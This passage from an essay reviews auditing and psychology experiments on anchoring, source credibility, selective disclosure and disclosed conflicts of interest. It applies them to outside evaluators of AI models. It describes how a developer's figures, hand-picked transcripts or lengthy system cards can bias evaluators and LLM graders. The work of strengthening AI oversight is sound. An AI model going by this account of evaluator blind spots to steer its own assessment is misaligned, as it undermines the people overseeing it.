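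However, Heintz and White found that seeing the client's figure first had only a limited effect on which figures the auditors would have investigated. The ranges the auditors would accept without investigating apparently shifted too, in a way that offset the change in their estimates. An auditor whose estimate moves toward the client's figure can still catch a misstatement by tolerating a smaller gap. Pike and colleagues found a similar null result across the early studies, in which auditors with biased estimates requested more information roughly as often as the others did. None of those studies supplied the information, so they could not show how the auditors would have interpreted it.

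Ten years later, *The Effect of Data Reliability on the Influence of Unaudited Values* (Heintz, White and Bedard, 1999) tested whether auditors rely less on a client's figure when they have reason to distrust it. Auditors estimated a client's gross profit percentage, some after learning that the client had made major changes to its accounting system or that earlier audits had led to material corrections. These warnings reduced the influence of the client's figure only when that figure was higher than the year before. The auditors may have been watching for inflated profits in particular, since a company has less to gain from understating them.

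*Strategic Considerations For Unaudited Account Values* mathematically analyzed the costs and risks of using the client's book value as evidence in these estimates. It found that doing so is effective only when the book value is within tolerable error, but an auditor has to test the value to find out whether it is.

### How the figure changes the search for a misstatement

Pike and colleagues went further than the earlier studies by following auditors from their first estimate to their final conclusion. The participants were 59 audit seniors from a Big 4 accounting firm, with about four years' experience on average. Each received a case drawn from a real audit, with background on a manufacturer, three years of audited accounts and some financial ratios. The company had reported a gross profit of $20.03 million, 15% more than the year before. The profit figure was $1 million too high because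 managers had failed to adjust standard costs (the preset costs used in the company's accounts) to match actual costs.

The experiment randomly assigned 31 of the 59 auditors to see the current year's unaudited accounts before estimating gross profit. The other 28 made their estimates without seeing them. All the auditors then received those accounts and a request from the audit manager to investigate the increase in profit. They considered five possible causes, and for each they saw one audit procedure that tested it, along with the results. Two of the causes were real changes in the business: cheaper raw materials and a shift toward more profitable products. The other three were errors: purchases recorded in the wrong period, out-of-date standard costs, and administrative costs charged to the wrong place. The results suggested that the standard costs were the cause, but didn't make this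 obvious.

| | Saw the client's figure first | Estimated first |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.74 million | $18.09 million |
| First rating of the client's figure (1 = materially misstated, 10 = reasonable) | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Likelihood of the innocent causes (out of 10) | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Likelihood of the error causes (out of 10) | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Ranked the most relevant procedure first | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
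| Chose the correct cause | 4 of 31 (13%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Final rating of the client's figure | 6.2 | 5.1 |

Seeing the client's figure raised the average estimate by $1.65 million, or roughly one and a half standard deviations. That is 85% of the distance between the other group's average and the client's figure. The correct gross profit was about $19.03 million, so the auditors who saw the client's figure were slightly more accurate on average, which fits the argument that a client's figure contains real information. But accuracy is the wrong standard here, because the same auditors did far worse at finding the misstatement.

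Auditors who saw the client's figure first made estimates that differed from it by an average of $780,000, less than the misstatement. For those who estimated first, the average difference was $1.9 million. The gap between the two groups could have been larger in a real audit. The experiment's audit manager told everyone to investigate, and without that instruction some of the first group might have simply accepted the client's figure.

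Auditors who had seen the client's figure first also considered the innocent causes much more likely than the errors, while those who had estimated first saw no significant difference in likelihood. The two groups' ratings of the errors were similar, so seeing the figure early seems to have made innocent explanations more convincing without making errors seem less likely.

The same preference appeared when the auditors ranked the five audit procedures by relevance. Those who had seen the client's figure gave higher ranks to the procedures that tested innocent causes, and only six gave the top rank to the procedure that could expose the misstatement. Of those six, two then chose the correct cause, compared with 14 of the 16 in the other group. Pike and colleagues conclude that identifying the best evidence may not be enough to overcome the bias, but six people are too few to establish that.

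Of the auditors who had seen the figure first, 65% settled on an innocent explanation, compared with about 15% of the others. Every auditor worked on a misstated account, so this difference by itself could just mean that the second group was more suspicious.

Of the auditors who saw the client's figure first, eleven blamed one of the three errors, and four of those chose the right one, about as many as guessing would produce. Among the auditors who made their own estimate first, about 24 blamed an error and 15 were right. The numbers are small and give only a partial answer, but they suggest that auditors who estimated first also used the evidence better. Repeating the experiment with a sound account would settle the question.

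The two groups differed much less in their final ratings of the client's figure than in their diagnoses. The ratings were about one point apart on the ten-point scale, down from more than two at the start, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Auditors who had estimated first became more comfortable with the client's figure as they went on, even though most of them had found the misstatement. This resembles the gap in Nelson's model between reaching a skeptical judgment and acting on it.

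Pike and colleagues explain their results by selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it. Their statistical analysis gives this some support, because seeing the figure early no longer had a significant direct effect on the final rating once they accounted for how auditors had judged the correct cause and its evidence. Later failures to replicate parts of the theory weaken the explanation, but not the finding that auditors who saw the figure first found the misstatement less often.

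### How investigation can explain a discrepancy away

An auditor whose estimate differs from the client's number has to find out why. Kinney and Haynes argue in *Analytical Procedure Results as Substantive Evidence* (1990) that this search favors the client even if the auditor reasons well at each step, because the auditor looks only for causes that would close the gap.

Suppose a company's labor costs rise unexpectedly by $10, its materials costs fall by $10, and a stock-counting mistake lowers its recorded costs by another $10. Total recorded costs are then $10 below the auditor's estimate. The auditor looks for something that would lower costs, finds the cheaper materials, and accepts them as the full explanation. Finding the rise in labor costs would show the auditor that $10 is still unexplained, but the auditor has no reason to look for a cause that would widen the gap.

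Kinney and Haynes give a numerical example of how much this could matter. Their assumptions, applied to 200 audits, give 120 sound accounts and 80 seriously misstated ones. The auditors' first comparison clears 60 of the sound accounts and 10 of the misstated ones, so they wrongly accept 5% of all accounts, as planned. They then investigate the remaining 130 and revise their expectations whenever they find a convincing explanation. This clears another 45 sound accounts but also 30 misstated ones. The auditors have now accepted 40 misstated accounts, or 20% of the total, which is four times the risk they had planned for.

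The size of the increase depends on what Kinney and Haynes assumed, not on measurements. But the auditing standard of the time encouraged this kind of search by suggesting that auditors who found an unexpected difference reconsider their own method and ask management about it. Kinney and Haynes doubted that managers would volunteer fraud or error as the cause.

AI evaluators can run into the same problem when their test makes a model look more dangerous than the developer's test did. The developer may reply, perhaps correctly, that the evaluator used the wrong settings or misread some transcripts. But if evaluators look for flaws only in results that disagree with the developer's, they will correct mistakes that make a model look dangerous and miss those that make it look safe.

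### Trusting a weak test because it agrees

In *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004) studied how a client's figure affects auditors' confidence in their own tests. They gave the accounts of a hypothetical bank to 67 supervising seniors, who had almost three years' experience on average. The seniors estimated the bank's interest income by multiplying its average loans for the year by an average interest rate. This test is weak because yearly averages can hide large differences between quarters and types of loan.

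Glover and colleagues rearranged some of the quarterly data so that the same calculation put one group's estimate $146,200 from the bank's figure and the other's $792,300 away. In the case, differences of $525,000 or more counted as material. The seniors then rated the strength of the evidence from 1 (useless) to 7 (strong enough to remove all doubt). The average rating was 3.9 in the group whose estimate was not materially different from the bank's figure and 2.9 in the other group, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations.

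These ratings alone do not show which group was wrong, since the auditors whose test disagreed with the client might have marked it down unfairly. To find out, Glover and colleagues had everyone repeat the estimate with quarterly figures for each type of loan, a stronger test that revealed a material misstatement. They then asked for a new rating of the original test. The auditors whose original test had agreed with the client lowered their rating from 3.9 to 2.7, while the other group's rating hardly changed, from 2.9 to 2.8. The first group had overlooked a weakness in the test that the second group had noticed.

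The first group might have lowered its rating only because the stronger test contradicted the weaker one. Glover and colleagues checked this with other auditors, for whom both tests agreed with the bank. These auditors also lowered their rating of the weaker test, from 3.7 to 3.1. This drop was half the size of the one in the main experiment, so the contradiction may explain some of the original drop but not all of it.

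If a client's figures are usually right, an auditor has some reason to trust a test more when it agrees with them. But an auditor who then uses the test to support the client's figure counts that figure twice, first as evidence that the test works and then as the claim the test confirms.

Auditors also have a practical reason to prefer a result that agrees with the client's figure. Glover and colleagues asked 68 auditors which result they would prefer, and 56 chose no significant difference, mostly because it meant less work. In the main experiment, auditors whose weak test gave a result that agreed with the bank's figure put the chance of a material misstatement at 11%, compared with 41% in the other group. Both groups raised their estimates to 48% after the stronger test.

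In a second experiment, some participants had to list weaknesses in the test before calculating its result, which always agreed with the bank's figure. This lowered the average rating of the test among 84 auditors from 4.1 to 3.3. It made no significant difference among 90 auditing students, whose averages were 2.9 and 2.8. Glover and colleagues infer that the request reminded auditors of something they already knew but the students had not yet learned. Auditors who listed weaknesses still rated the test higher than auditors in the first experiment did after seeing a better one.

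An evaluator whose quick test of a model gives the same result as the developer's is in the same position as the auditors whose weak test matched the bank's figure. A short test with few attempts could easily miss a dangerous ability, and it is no better at finding one when the developer's test has missed it too.

### How general the effect is, and who resists it

Anchoring is one of the best-replicated effects in psychology. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated 13 published effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the strongest. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports a large average effect. According to the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect*, estimates typically move toward the anchor even when people deliberately try to resist it.

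Most of that research involves people answering questions outside their own field, so evidence from practising auditors matters more here. *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* (Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker, 2021) found anchoring among 85 auditors in Switzerland. The effect varied with the size of the auditors' firm and their experience, and those who knew about such biases were less prone to them.

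Henrizi and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to represent Swiss auditors and that their tasks were simpler than real audit work. It is also hard to infer that knowing about anchoring protects auditors, because the researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, and auditors who have read about anchoring may be more careful in other ways. Bazerman cites early research in which awareness of biases did little to reduce them.

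Experts can also anchor on their own expectations, as the auditors in Butler's study did on their idea of the usual risk. A pessimistic expectation can make an auditor less swayed by a client's optimistic figure, but may also cause more false alarms.

Research on confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, is less consistent. Kinney and Haynes reviewed several experiments on it:

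- Auditors judging whether a company would survive generally gave more weight to signs of failure than to signs of health. A later experiment on internal controls had essentially the same result.
- In another study of internal controls, evidence against the auditors' initial view influenced them more than evidence for it.
- Auditors in a further study did not seek confirming evidence unless the researchers specifically asked them to.
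- When researchers recorded four auditors thinking aloud during an analytical review, the two managers took care to guard against confirmation bias and the two seniors were less likely to.

In the think-aloud study and one other in the review, auditors were also reluctant to reduce detailed testing even when the results of an analytical procedure seemed to support doing so. That is hard to reconcile with a general eagerness to accept the client's account. One possible explanation is that training makes auditors alert to bad news in general, while a specific figure still affects what they expect to find. In most of the experiments with reassuring results, the auditors had no client estimate that could influence their expectations.

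Evaluators now also use language models to read transcripts and grade test runs. Results from human auditors are a poor guide to whether those models anchor on the developer's score. To test this directly, evaluators could have a model grade the same transcripts with and without the score in its instructions, then compare both sets of grades with answers they already know. The transcripts would need to include both good and bad behavior. This test is easier to run on models than on people, because a model can grade each transcript again with no memory of having seen the score.

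### From a case file to a months-long engagement

Pike and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to groups and gave them otherwise identical cases, so seeing the client's figure early almost certainly caused the difference in how many found the misstatement. Records of real audits rarely allow such a firm conclusion, because auditors who rely heavily on a client's figures may have good reasons to, such as a long history of accurate accounts.

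The size of the effect is much less certain. Auditors in the experiment worked alone, while a real audit team has reviewers who might catch a colleague's mistake. The experiment also had no time limit, and Pike and colleagues suspect that under time pressure, auditors who had estimated first might have behaved more like the others. All the auditors received a list of causes that included the right one, whereas in practice auditors often have to think of the causes themselves. Pike and colleagues expect that auditors who had already seen the client's figure would then think of mostly innocent causes, which would make the effect larger outside the laboratory.

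Evidence from real audits suggests that review does not remove the problem. Glover and colleagues cite an American oversight panel that examined audit files in 2000. Where analytical procedures were the main test, the panel found them too weak about 20% of the time, even though the files came from firms with normal review processes. The panel did not test whether clients' figures had caused this. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk* reports signs of anchoring in auditors' risk judgments on real engagements, after controlling for the client's actual risk. This suggests that anchoring occurs outside experiments, though these judgments were about the client as a whole, not a figure the client supplied.

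The participants also knew nothing about the client beyond the case file. Pike and colleagues compare this to a first-year audit and suggest it may have made the auditors more willing to rely on the client's figure. Embedded AI evaluators are in a similar position, since their arrangements with developers began only in autumn 2026. Over several months they will have many chances to find evidence against a developer's conclusions, but will also work among people who believe them. An experiment with a single case cannot show which will influence the evaluators more.

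## Experiments on whether people discount evidence by its source

Auditors who see a client's figure before making their own estimate are influenced by it, even though they know it came from the client. Under auditing standards, they should treat evidence from the client as generally less reliable than evidence from outside. Since about 1980, researchers have tested whether auditors do this. The results depend on the auditor's role, what else the auditor knows about the source, and whether a second source is available for comparison.

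### What auditing standards tell auditors

AS 1105, the American standard on audit evidence, ranks evidence partly by where it comes from. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly, for instance by watching a stock count, is more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. A company's own information is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it. ISA 500, the international standard, has similar rules of thumb but warns of exceptions. For example, an outside source may know too little, and an expert hired by management may not be objective.

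Companies often give auditors information that came from someone else, such as a file of bank transactions. The bank is independent, but the company could have altered the file. In 2024 the PCAOB added a rule on such electronic information to AS 1105, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. They must also either test the information for changes by the company or test the company's controls over handling it. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents American audit firms, complained that talks with the board's staff had not made the rule clear enough. Two months later the PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement to help auditors apply it. The same problem arises when a developer prints an outside tester's results in its system card, because readers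 can't tell whether the developer shortened or reworded them.

The international standard, ISA 500, is also being revised. In June 2026 the IAASB (2026) unanimously approved a draft that it says strengthens the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. According to its work plan, the IAASB aims to have a final version in the last quarter of 2027.

These standards do not specify how much auditors should discount evidence. McCallen, Agoglia and Bennett (2020), in *Re-thinking Source Credibility*, note that auditors must consider the source of evidence but get no guidance on which facts about the source matter or how to combine them with the evidence. They also note that competence is specific to a subject. A developer's engineers may be the best authorities on how they trained a model and still know little about whether it could help someone make a biological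 weapon.

### When auditors notice the source

In one of the first tests, Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Are Auditors' Judgments Sufficiently Regressive?*, gave auditors a description of financial difficulties that came either from an independent third party or from the client's credit manager, who had more reason to slant it. When auditors saw only one version, the source had no detectable effect on their judgments. In another experiment, auditors did take the source into account when they judged two cases in succession, one with a more reliable source than the other.

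The auditors evidently knew that independent sources are more reliable, but used that knowledge only when they had two sources to compare. The second experiment may also exaggerate how much auditors discount evidence by its source at work, since seeing two cases that differ in source gives participants a strong hint about what the researchers are studying. AI evaluators usually receive a given piece of evidence only from the developer, so like the auditors in the first experiment, they have no second source to compare.

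Later studies found more sensitivity to the source. *Expert Judgment in the Audit Team* (Bamber, 1983) examined how audit managers rely on less senior auditors' work. In *Auditors' Sensitivity to Source Reliability* (Hirst, 1994), auditors estimated an inventory misstatement using evidence from either another auditor or the client's chief financial officer, and the source either was or was not a specialist. Both the source's independence and its competence affected the estimates. Glover and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that auditors are generally sensitive to a source's competence and objectivity.

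However, auditors may respond more to competence than to objectivity. In a 1986 experiment, Loren Margheim varied both qualities in a client's internal auditors, the employees who check the company's own records. External auditors planned fewer hours when the internal auditors were highly competent, but did not adjust their plans for the internal auditors' objectivity. Al-Akra (2018) found instead that objectivity had the most influence on how much senior external auditors in Jordan relied on internal auditors. The two studies are more than thirty years apart and come from different countries, so the disagreement could reflect differences in training, local practice or how the researchers described the internal auditors.

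An auditor who considered only a source's competence would be a worrying precedent for AI evaluators, because the main reason to discount a developer's evidence is the developer's interest in the result. Developers employ many of the people who know most about frontier models, and few outsiders would doubt their technical ability.

Auditors also seem to assume competence unless they hear otherwise. Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *The Effects of Source-Competence Information and Its Timing on Auditors' Performance*, gave auditors management's explanation for an unexpected change in the accounts. They told some auditors that management was highly competent, others that it was not, and a control group nothing about its competence. Auditors trusted the explanation less when told that management was less competent, whether they heard this before or after reading the explanation. The control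 group's judgments differed significantly from those of the low-competence group but not from those of the high-competence group. An evaluator who doesn't know who ran a developer's test, or how carefully, could similarly assume that it was run competently.

Goodwin (1999), in *The Effects of Source Integrity and Consistency of Evidence on Auditors' Judgments*, studied a source's integrity separately from its independence. Auditors judged the likelihood of a lawsuit and of overstated inventory, using evidence from a source inside or outside the company with either high or low integrity. Integrity affected their judgments for both kinds of source, which is sensible because a dishonest outsider can mislead an auditor as easily as a dishonest manager can. Auditors gave integrity more weight when other information conflicted with what the source had told them. But auditors who have no reason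 to doubt a client's integrity may therefore discount its evidence very little.

An auditor's role also affects how they respond to a source. Reimers and Fennema (1999), in *The audit review process and sensitivity to information source objectivity*, assigned auditors either to calculate an allowance for customers' unpaid debts or to review a colleague's calculation. Both groups then received new information, from either the client or an independent credit agency, and reconsidered their decisions. Only the reviewers responded to the source of the information. Reimers and Fennema conclude that a reviewer provides more than a second opinion, because reviewers may process evidence differently from preparers.

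One possible reason is that preparers concentrate on the details of their own calculation. If the same is true of AI evaluators, someone who has spent a week analyzing a developer's transcripts may pay less attention to who selected the transcripts than a colleague who reads only the draft report. But reviewers can also be biased. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an experiment in which reviewers learned that the auditor who prepared the work had found the client's controller either extremely pleasant or arrogant and condescending. The two descriptions led to widely different recommendations. Embedded evaluators work beside a developer's staff for months, and their impressions of the staff could influence colleagues who never meet them.

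### How large the discount should be

Outside auditing, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) studied how people combine a source's expertise with its bias. Participants judged the value of a used car after reading estimates from people with more or less mechanical expertise, who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. The results fitted a model in which people first correct an estimate for the source's bias and then weight it by the source's expertise. With a single source, a simplified version is:

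judgment = (w₀ × own estimate + w × (source's estimate − bias correction)) ÷ (w₀ + w)

Here w is the weight given to the source, which depends mainly on expertise, and w₀ is the weight given to the judge's own estimate. Suppose a judge thinks a car is worth $4,000, a source values it at $5,000, and the judge would subtract $500 from the source's value if the source were the seller's friend. With w₀ = 1 and an expert source with w = 3, the judgment is $4,750 if the expert is neutral and $4,375 if the expert is the seller's friend. For a novice with w = 1, the judgments are $4,500 and $4,250. The friendship lowers the judgment by $375 for the expert and $250 for the novice, so bias has a larger effect when the source is more expert. Birnbaum and Stegner found this pattern in their data.

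The model also separates the mistake of giving a developer's estimate a low weight, which would waste the developer's knowledge, from the mistake of giving it a high weight without correcting for bias, which would bring the bias into the evaluator's judgment. An evaluator who knew the size and direction of the developer's past errors could correct the new estimate and still give it considerable weight.

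Auditors sometimes discount evidence too much. Haynes studied how auditors use what managers tell them, using a theory called cascaded inference. The theory separates doubt about the source (whether the reported fact is true) from doubt about the evidence (how much the fact would prove if true).

Suppose a fact would hold for 90% of sound claims and 30% of unsound ones. Confirming it directly would triple the odds that the claim is sound. Now suppose the evaluator has only the word of the developer, who always reports the fact when it is true and reports it half the time when it is false. The evaluator would hear the report for 95% of sound claims (90% + half of 10%) and 65% of unsound ones (30% + half of 70%), so the report would multiply the odds by only about 1.5.

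In Haynes's experiment, auditors were more sensitive to doubts about the source than to doubts about the evidence, contrary to the theory's predictions. Evidence from management also changed auditors' beliefs less than it changed non-auditors' beliefs, and in some conditions auditors may have failed to recognize its value. These results count against the idea that auditors simply believe their clients. One explanation is that auditors discount a manager's spoken answer because its source is obvious, but pay less attention to the source of a figure they use in a calculation.

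### Detailed figures and untested assumptions

Companies can also influence auditors by how they present evidence. *Use of high quantification evidence in fair value audits* (Joe, Vandervelde and Wu, 2017) examines audits of fair values, which are estimates of what an asset would sell for. Without a market price, these estimates depend on management's assumptions, and earlier research had shown that managers use those assumptions to bias the result.

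Joe and colleagues varied how much of the client's evidence was quantified and how risky the client's control environment was. Auditors devoted the smallest share of their effort to the subjective assumptions when the evidence was highly quantified and the client was high-risk, even though greater risk should have led them to examine those assumptions more closely. A regulator's alert reminding auditors to focus on inputs that management could bias led them to plan more work overall, but they still gave too small a share of it to those inputs. Joe and colleagues warn that managers could exploit this by supplying plenty of numbers to distract auditors from doubtful assumptions.

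Auditors have a professional reason to prefer testing numbers, because supervisors can check a recalculated total much more easily than they can check whether an auditor thought hard enough about an assumption. *Effects of Procedure Frame, Procedure Verifiability, and Audit Efficiency Pressure* (Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney, 2012) cites regulators' inspection reports and interviews with 24 experienced auditors, which suggest that auditors spend too little effort on management's assumptions compared with its arithmetic.

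In an experiment by Maksymov and colleagues, 49 audit managers from two Big 4 firms planned hours for 15 procedures to check a fair value. One group's procedures were to check whether management's assumptions and calculations were appropriate, and the other group's were to check whether they were *not* appropriate. The managers planned an average of 26.25 hours with the positive wording and strong pressure to be efficient, compared with 41.55 hours with the negative wording and little pressure. The wording had about three times as much effect on procedures whose quality was hard to verify as on the others. The 27 managers who believed the wording would not affect their plans were just as susceptible to it as the rest. The researchers did not know the right number of hours, so the experiment can't show whether the longer plans were better.

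A detailed explanation can also offset suspicion about motives. In an experiment by Glover, Jiambalvo and Kennedy (2000), auditors received managers' explanations for an unexpected change in the accounts. Some managers had an explicit incentive to misstate the reason, and some gave extensive supporting detail. Most auditors planned to gather more information only when the manager had an incentive and gave little detail. They were less likely to look further when a manager with the same incentive gave a detailed explanation.

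Risk reports give AI developers similar opportunities, whether or not they intend to use them. A report might contain hundreds of test scores and only a paragraph on whether the model performed as well as it could. Evaluators could spend most of a short assessment recalculating the scores and appear thorough, even if the report's conclusion depended mainly on that paragraph.

### Contrary evidence from an AI system

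Commerford and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's complex estimate. The evidence was the same except that it came from either a human specialist or the audit firm's own AI system. Auditors who received it from the AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who received it from the specialist, particularly when the client had used relatively objective inputs. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for this tendency to discount advice more when it comes from a computer than when it comes from a person.

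In this case, discounting by source helped the client. Because the auditors were more skeptical of the AI system's evidence against management's figure, they were less skeptical of the figure itself. A researcher who measured only their skepticism of the AI system would have found them more skeptical, even though they were letting more of a possible misstatement stand.

The effect seems to depend on how specific the system's explanation of its result is. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found signs of algorithm aversion when the explanation was vague. When it was more specific, auditors relied more on the system and less on human specialists. They argue that auditors given little detail fall back on simple cues, such as whether the source is human, while those given more detail judge the evidence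 itself.

AI evaluators increasingly use language models to search transcripts for bad behavior, so they often have to choose between a model's finding and the developer's explanation. Experience with these tools may make them less averse than auditors to a model's findings, or more aware of its mistakes. If a model flags a transcript that the developer considered harmless, the evaluator could compare the flagged passage with the developer's explanation, whereas a score alone would be easier to dismiss.

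### Missing information

In theory, buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, but to do so they must think about why the seller is silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game to test whether people do this. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number and earned more for guessing accurately. The sender earned more when the guess was high.

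In theory, receivers should take silence to mean a 1. In practice, senders usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the sender was silent. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would react, so hiding a low number was a sensible strategy. Receivers became more skeptical when they learned the true number after each round. AI evaluators rarely get this feedback, because a developer that withholds a result seldom reveals it later.

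In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin and colleagues later studied senders who had to report their number truthfully but could present it as a long sum. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in interpreting the reports. A long system card can therefore leave readers with too favorable an impression even if it contains every bad result, though length alone is not evidence that the developer intended this.

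Selection is another way to mislead with true information. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina and colleagues, 2024), senders chose which pieces of evidence to show from a larger set. Selection often distorted communication more than outright concealment did, and some receivers partly ignored that the evidence had been selected. This applies directly to the sample transcripts that developers give evaluators, because ten reassuring transcripts mean much less if the developer picked them from a thousand than if the evaluator drew them at random.

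Receivers in these games knew that the sender had the information and wanted a favorable judgment. Readers of system cards are often less sure of both, so the right discount is smaller than in the games and harder to work out. Still, the experiments show that many people infer too little from silence even when the rules make its meaning fairly clear.

### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that telling people about an adviser's interests, a natural remedy for biased advice, could make matters worse. Participants called estimators guessed how much money was in jars of coins after a brief look from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimators were accurate, and others earned more when the estimators guessed high. Where advisers had this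 conflict of interest, one group of estimators knew how their adviser earned money and another did not.

Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators' own guesses averaged roughly $14, $17 and $18. Estimators who knew of the conflict guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 when it was hidden, but the advice was also $4 higher, so their guesses were further from the truth.

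Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice more biased. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt that they owed estimators less protection once they had warned them. The estimators could not know how much the advisers had exaggerated. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers again found that people discounted advice too little when a conflict of interest was disclosed. People did better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side. Joyce and Biddle's auditors likewise responded to the source when they had two sources to compare.

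Disclosure had different effects in other experiments. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid conflicts of interest often did so when they had to disclose them. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can make advice less biased when advisers feel a strong duty to put clients first. In the coin experiment, advisers could not avoid the conflict and had no professional duty to the estimators.

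Readers sometimes heavily discount evidence from a source with a disclosed interest. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funding. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after reading about an industry-funded trial as after reading about a government-funded one. The discount was similar for rigorous and weak trials.

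### Independence notes in AI assessments

Outside evaluators often include notes about their independence in their assessments, such as METR's disclosures of free model access and social ties, or Transluce's statement about payment for its OpenAI pilot. Readers can use these notes to judge whether an evaluator might favor the developer, but not to determine how much any interest affected the conclusion. The estimators in the coin experiment had the same difficulty, because they knew which way the advice was biased but not by how much.

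The comparison is weaker for the evaluators themselves, because Cain's advisers were anonymous and earned money directly from high guesses. METR and Transluce publish under their own names and depend on a reputation for independence, so disclosure is less likely to make them exaggerate. Transluce refused any payment beyond its costs, like the advisers who avoided conflicts in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, although it may have had other reasons.

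A note saying that an evaluator is independent could also draw attention away from the developer's role. A reader who sees that the evaluator took no money from the developer might trust every number in its report, including those the developer supplied. Stating who supplied each number would address this problem better than a note about the evaluator's finances, since an independent evaluator can still rely on biased evidence.

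No one has tested how readers of AI assessments respond to these notes. Studies of coin jars and drug trials do not make clear whether policymakers would ignore a note about free model access, discount the whole report because of it, or become more careful only about the conclusions that depend on the evaluator's judgment. It is also unclear whether writing the note changes the evaluator's judgment, and whether readers would respond differently if they could compare the report with one by an organisation that has no relationship with the developer.

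## Experiments on reducing the pull of a supplied figure

Researchers have tried to weaken the influence of a supplied figure by changing the order in which people see information, how they think about a claim, and how organisations choose, train and supervise them. Many of the experiments count any rise in doubt as an improvement. A stricter test is discrimination, the ability to tell unsound claims from sound ones. Few of the experiments included both kinds of claim, so most of the evidence on discrimination is indirect.

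### Seeing the evidence before the conclusion

The most direct remedy is to hold back the client's figure until auditors have made their own estimate. In the experiment by Pike and colleagues, auditors who made their own estimate first were about four times as likely to find the misstatement. Management can influence auditors with a category as well as a number. In 2008 Christine Earley, Vicky Hoffman and Jennifer Joe found that when auditors classified the severity of weaknesses in a company's controls, knowing management's classification influenced their own.

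McDaniel and Kinney (1995), in *Expectation-Formation Guidance in the Auditors Review of Interim Financial Information*, studied a milder remedy, giving auditors explicit instructions for forming an expectation. Glover and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such instructions can improve auditors' expectations. A more accurate expectation helps an auditor clear sound figures as well as catch unsound ones, so this guidance could help auditors tell the two apart better than a general warning to be careful would.

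Forensic scientists have developed the most detailed procedures for controlling the order of information. When a fingerprint examiner compares a crime-scene print with a suspect's, knowledge of the case can change the result. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early demonstration in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

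A developer's test results are relevant to an evaluator's work but can also distort it, much as a suspect's fingerprint can bias a forensic examiner. A laboratory can withhold a confession from its examiners, but they need the suspect's print for the comparison, and seeing it may suggest what to look for in a blurred mark from the crime scene.

In 2008 a group of scientists and lawyers proposed sequential unmasking, in which examiners analyze the crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's sample. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a stricter version, called linear sequential unmasking:

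1. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence alone and documents its features.
2. The examiner records a level of confidence in each judgment, for example green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable.
3. The examiner then sees the suspect's sample and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within set limits, and documents every change.

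The original procedure allowed unlimited changes as long as examiners documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. The limit could also depend on the examiner's confidence. An examiner could revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, while a change to a confident one might need a blind review by a colleague, or the laboratory might forbid it.

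According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

A later version, Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E), extends the method to expert judgments that do not involve comparing two samples. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* that experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is most relevant, most objective and least likely to bias them. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a tool that helps laboratories do this, and notes that laboratories previously had little concrete guidance.

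### Trials of sequencing

Controlled trials of sequencing have been disappointing. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most of whom had no experience of such work, to assess a fictional offender's risk of reoffending. The participants scored the case on a short standard scale, learned what the correct score implied, and said how closely their final assessment would follow it. One group saw only the information the scale required. A second group also saw irrelevant details before scoring, and a third saw the same details after scoring but before the final assessment.

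The irrelevant details biased the final assessments, and delaying the details did not reduce the bias. The data were about 23 times as likely if the details caused bias as if they did not, and more than six times as likely if the delay made no difference as if it reduced the bias.

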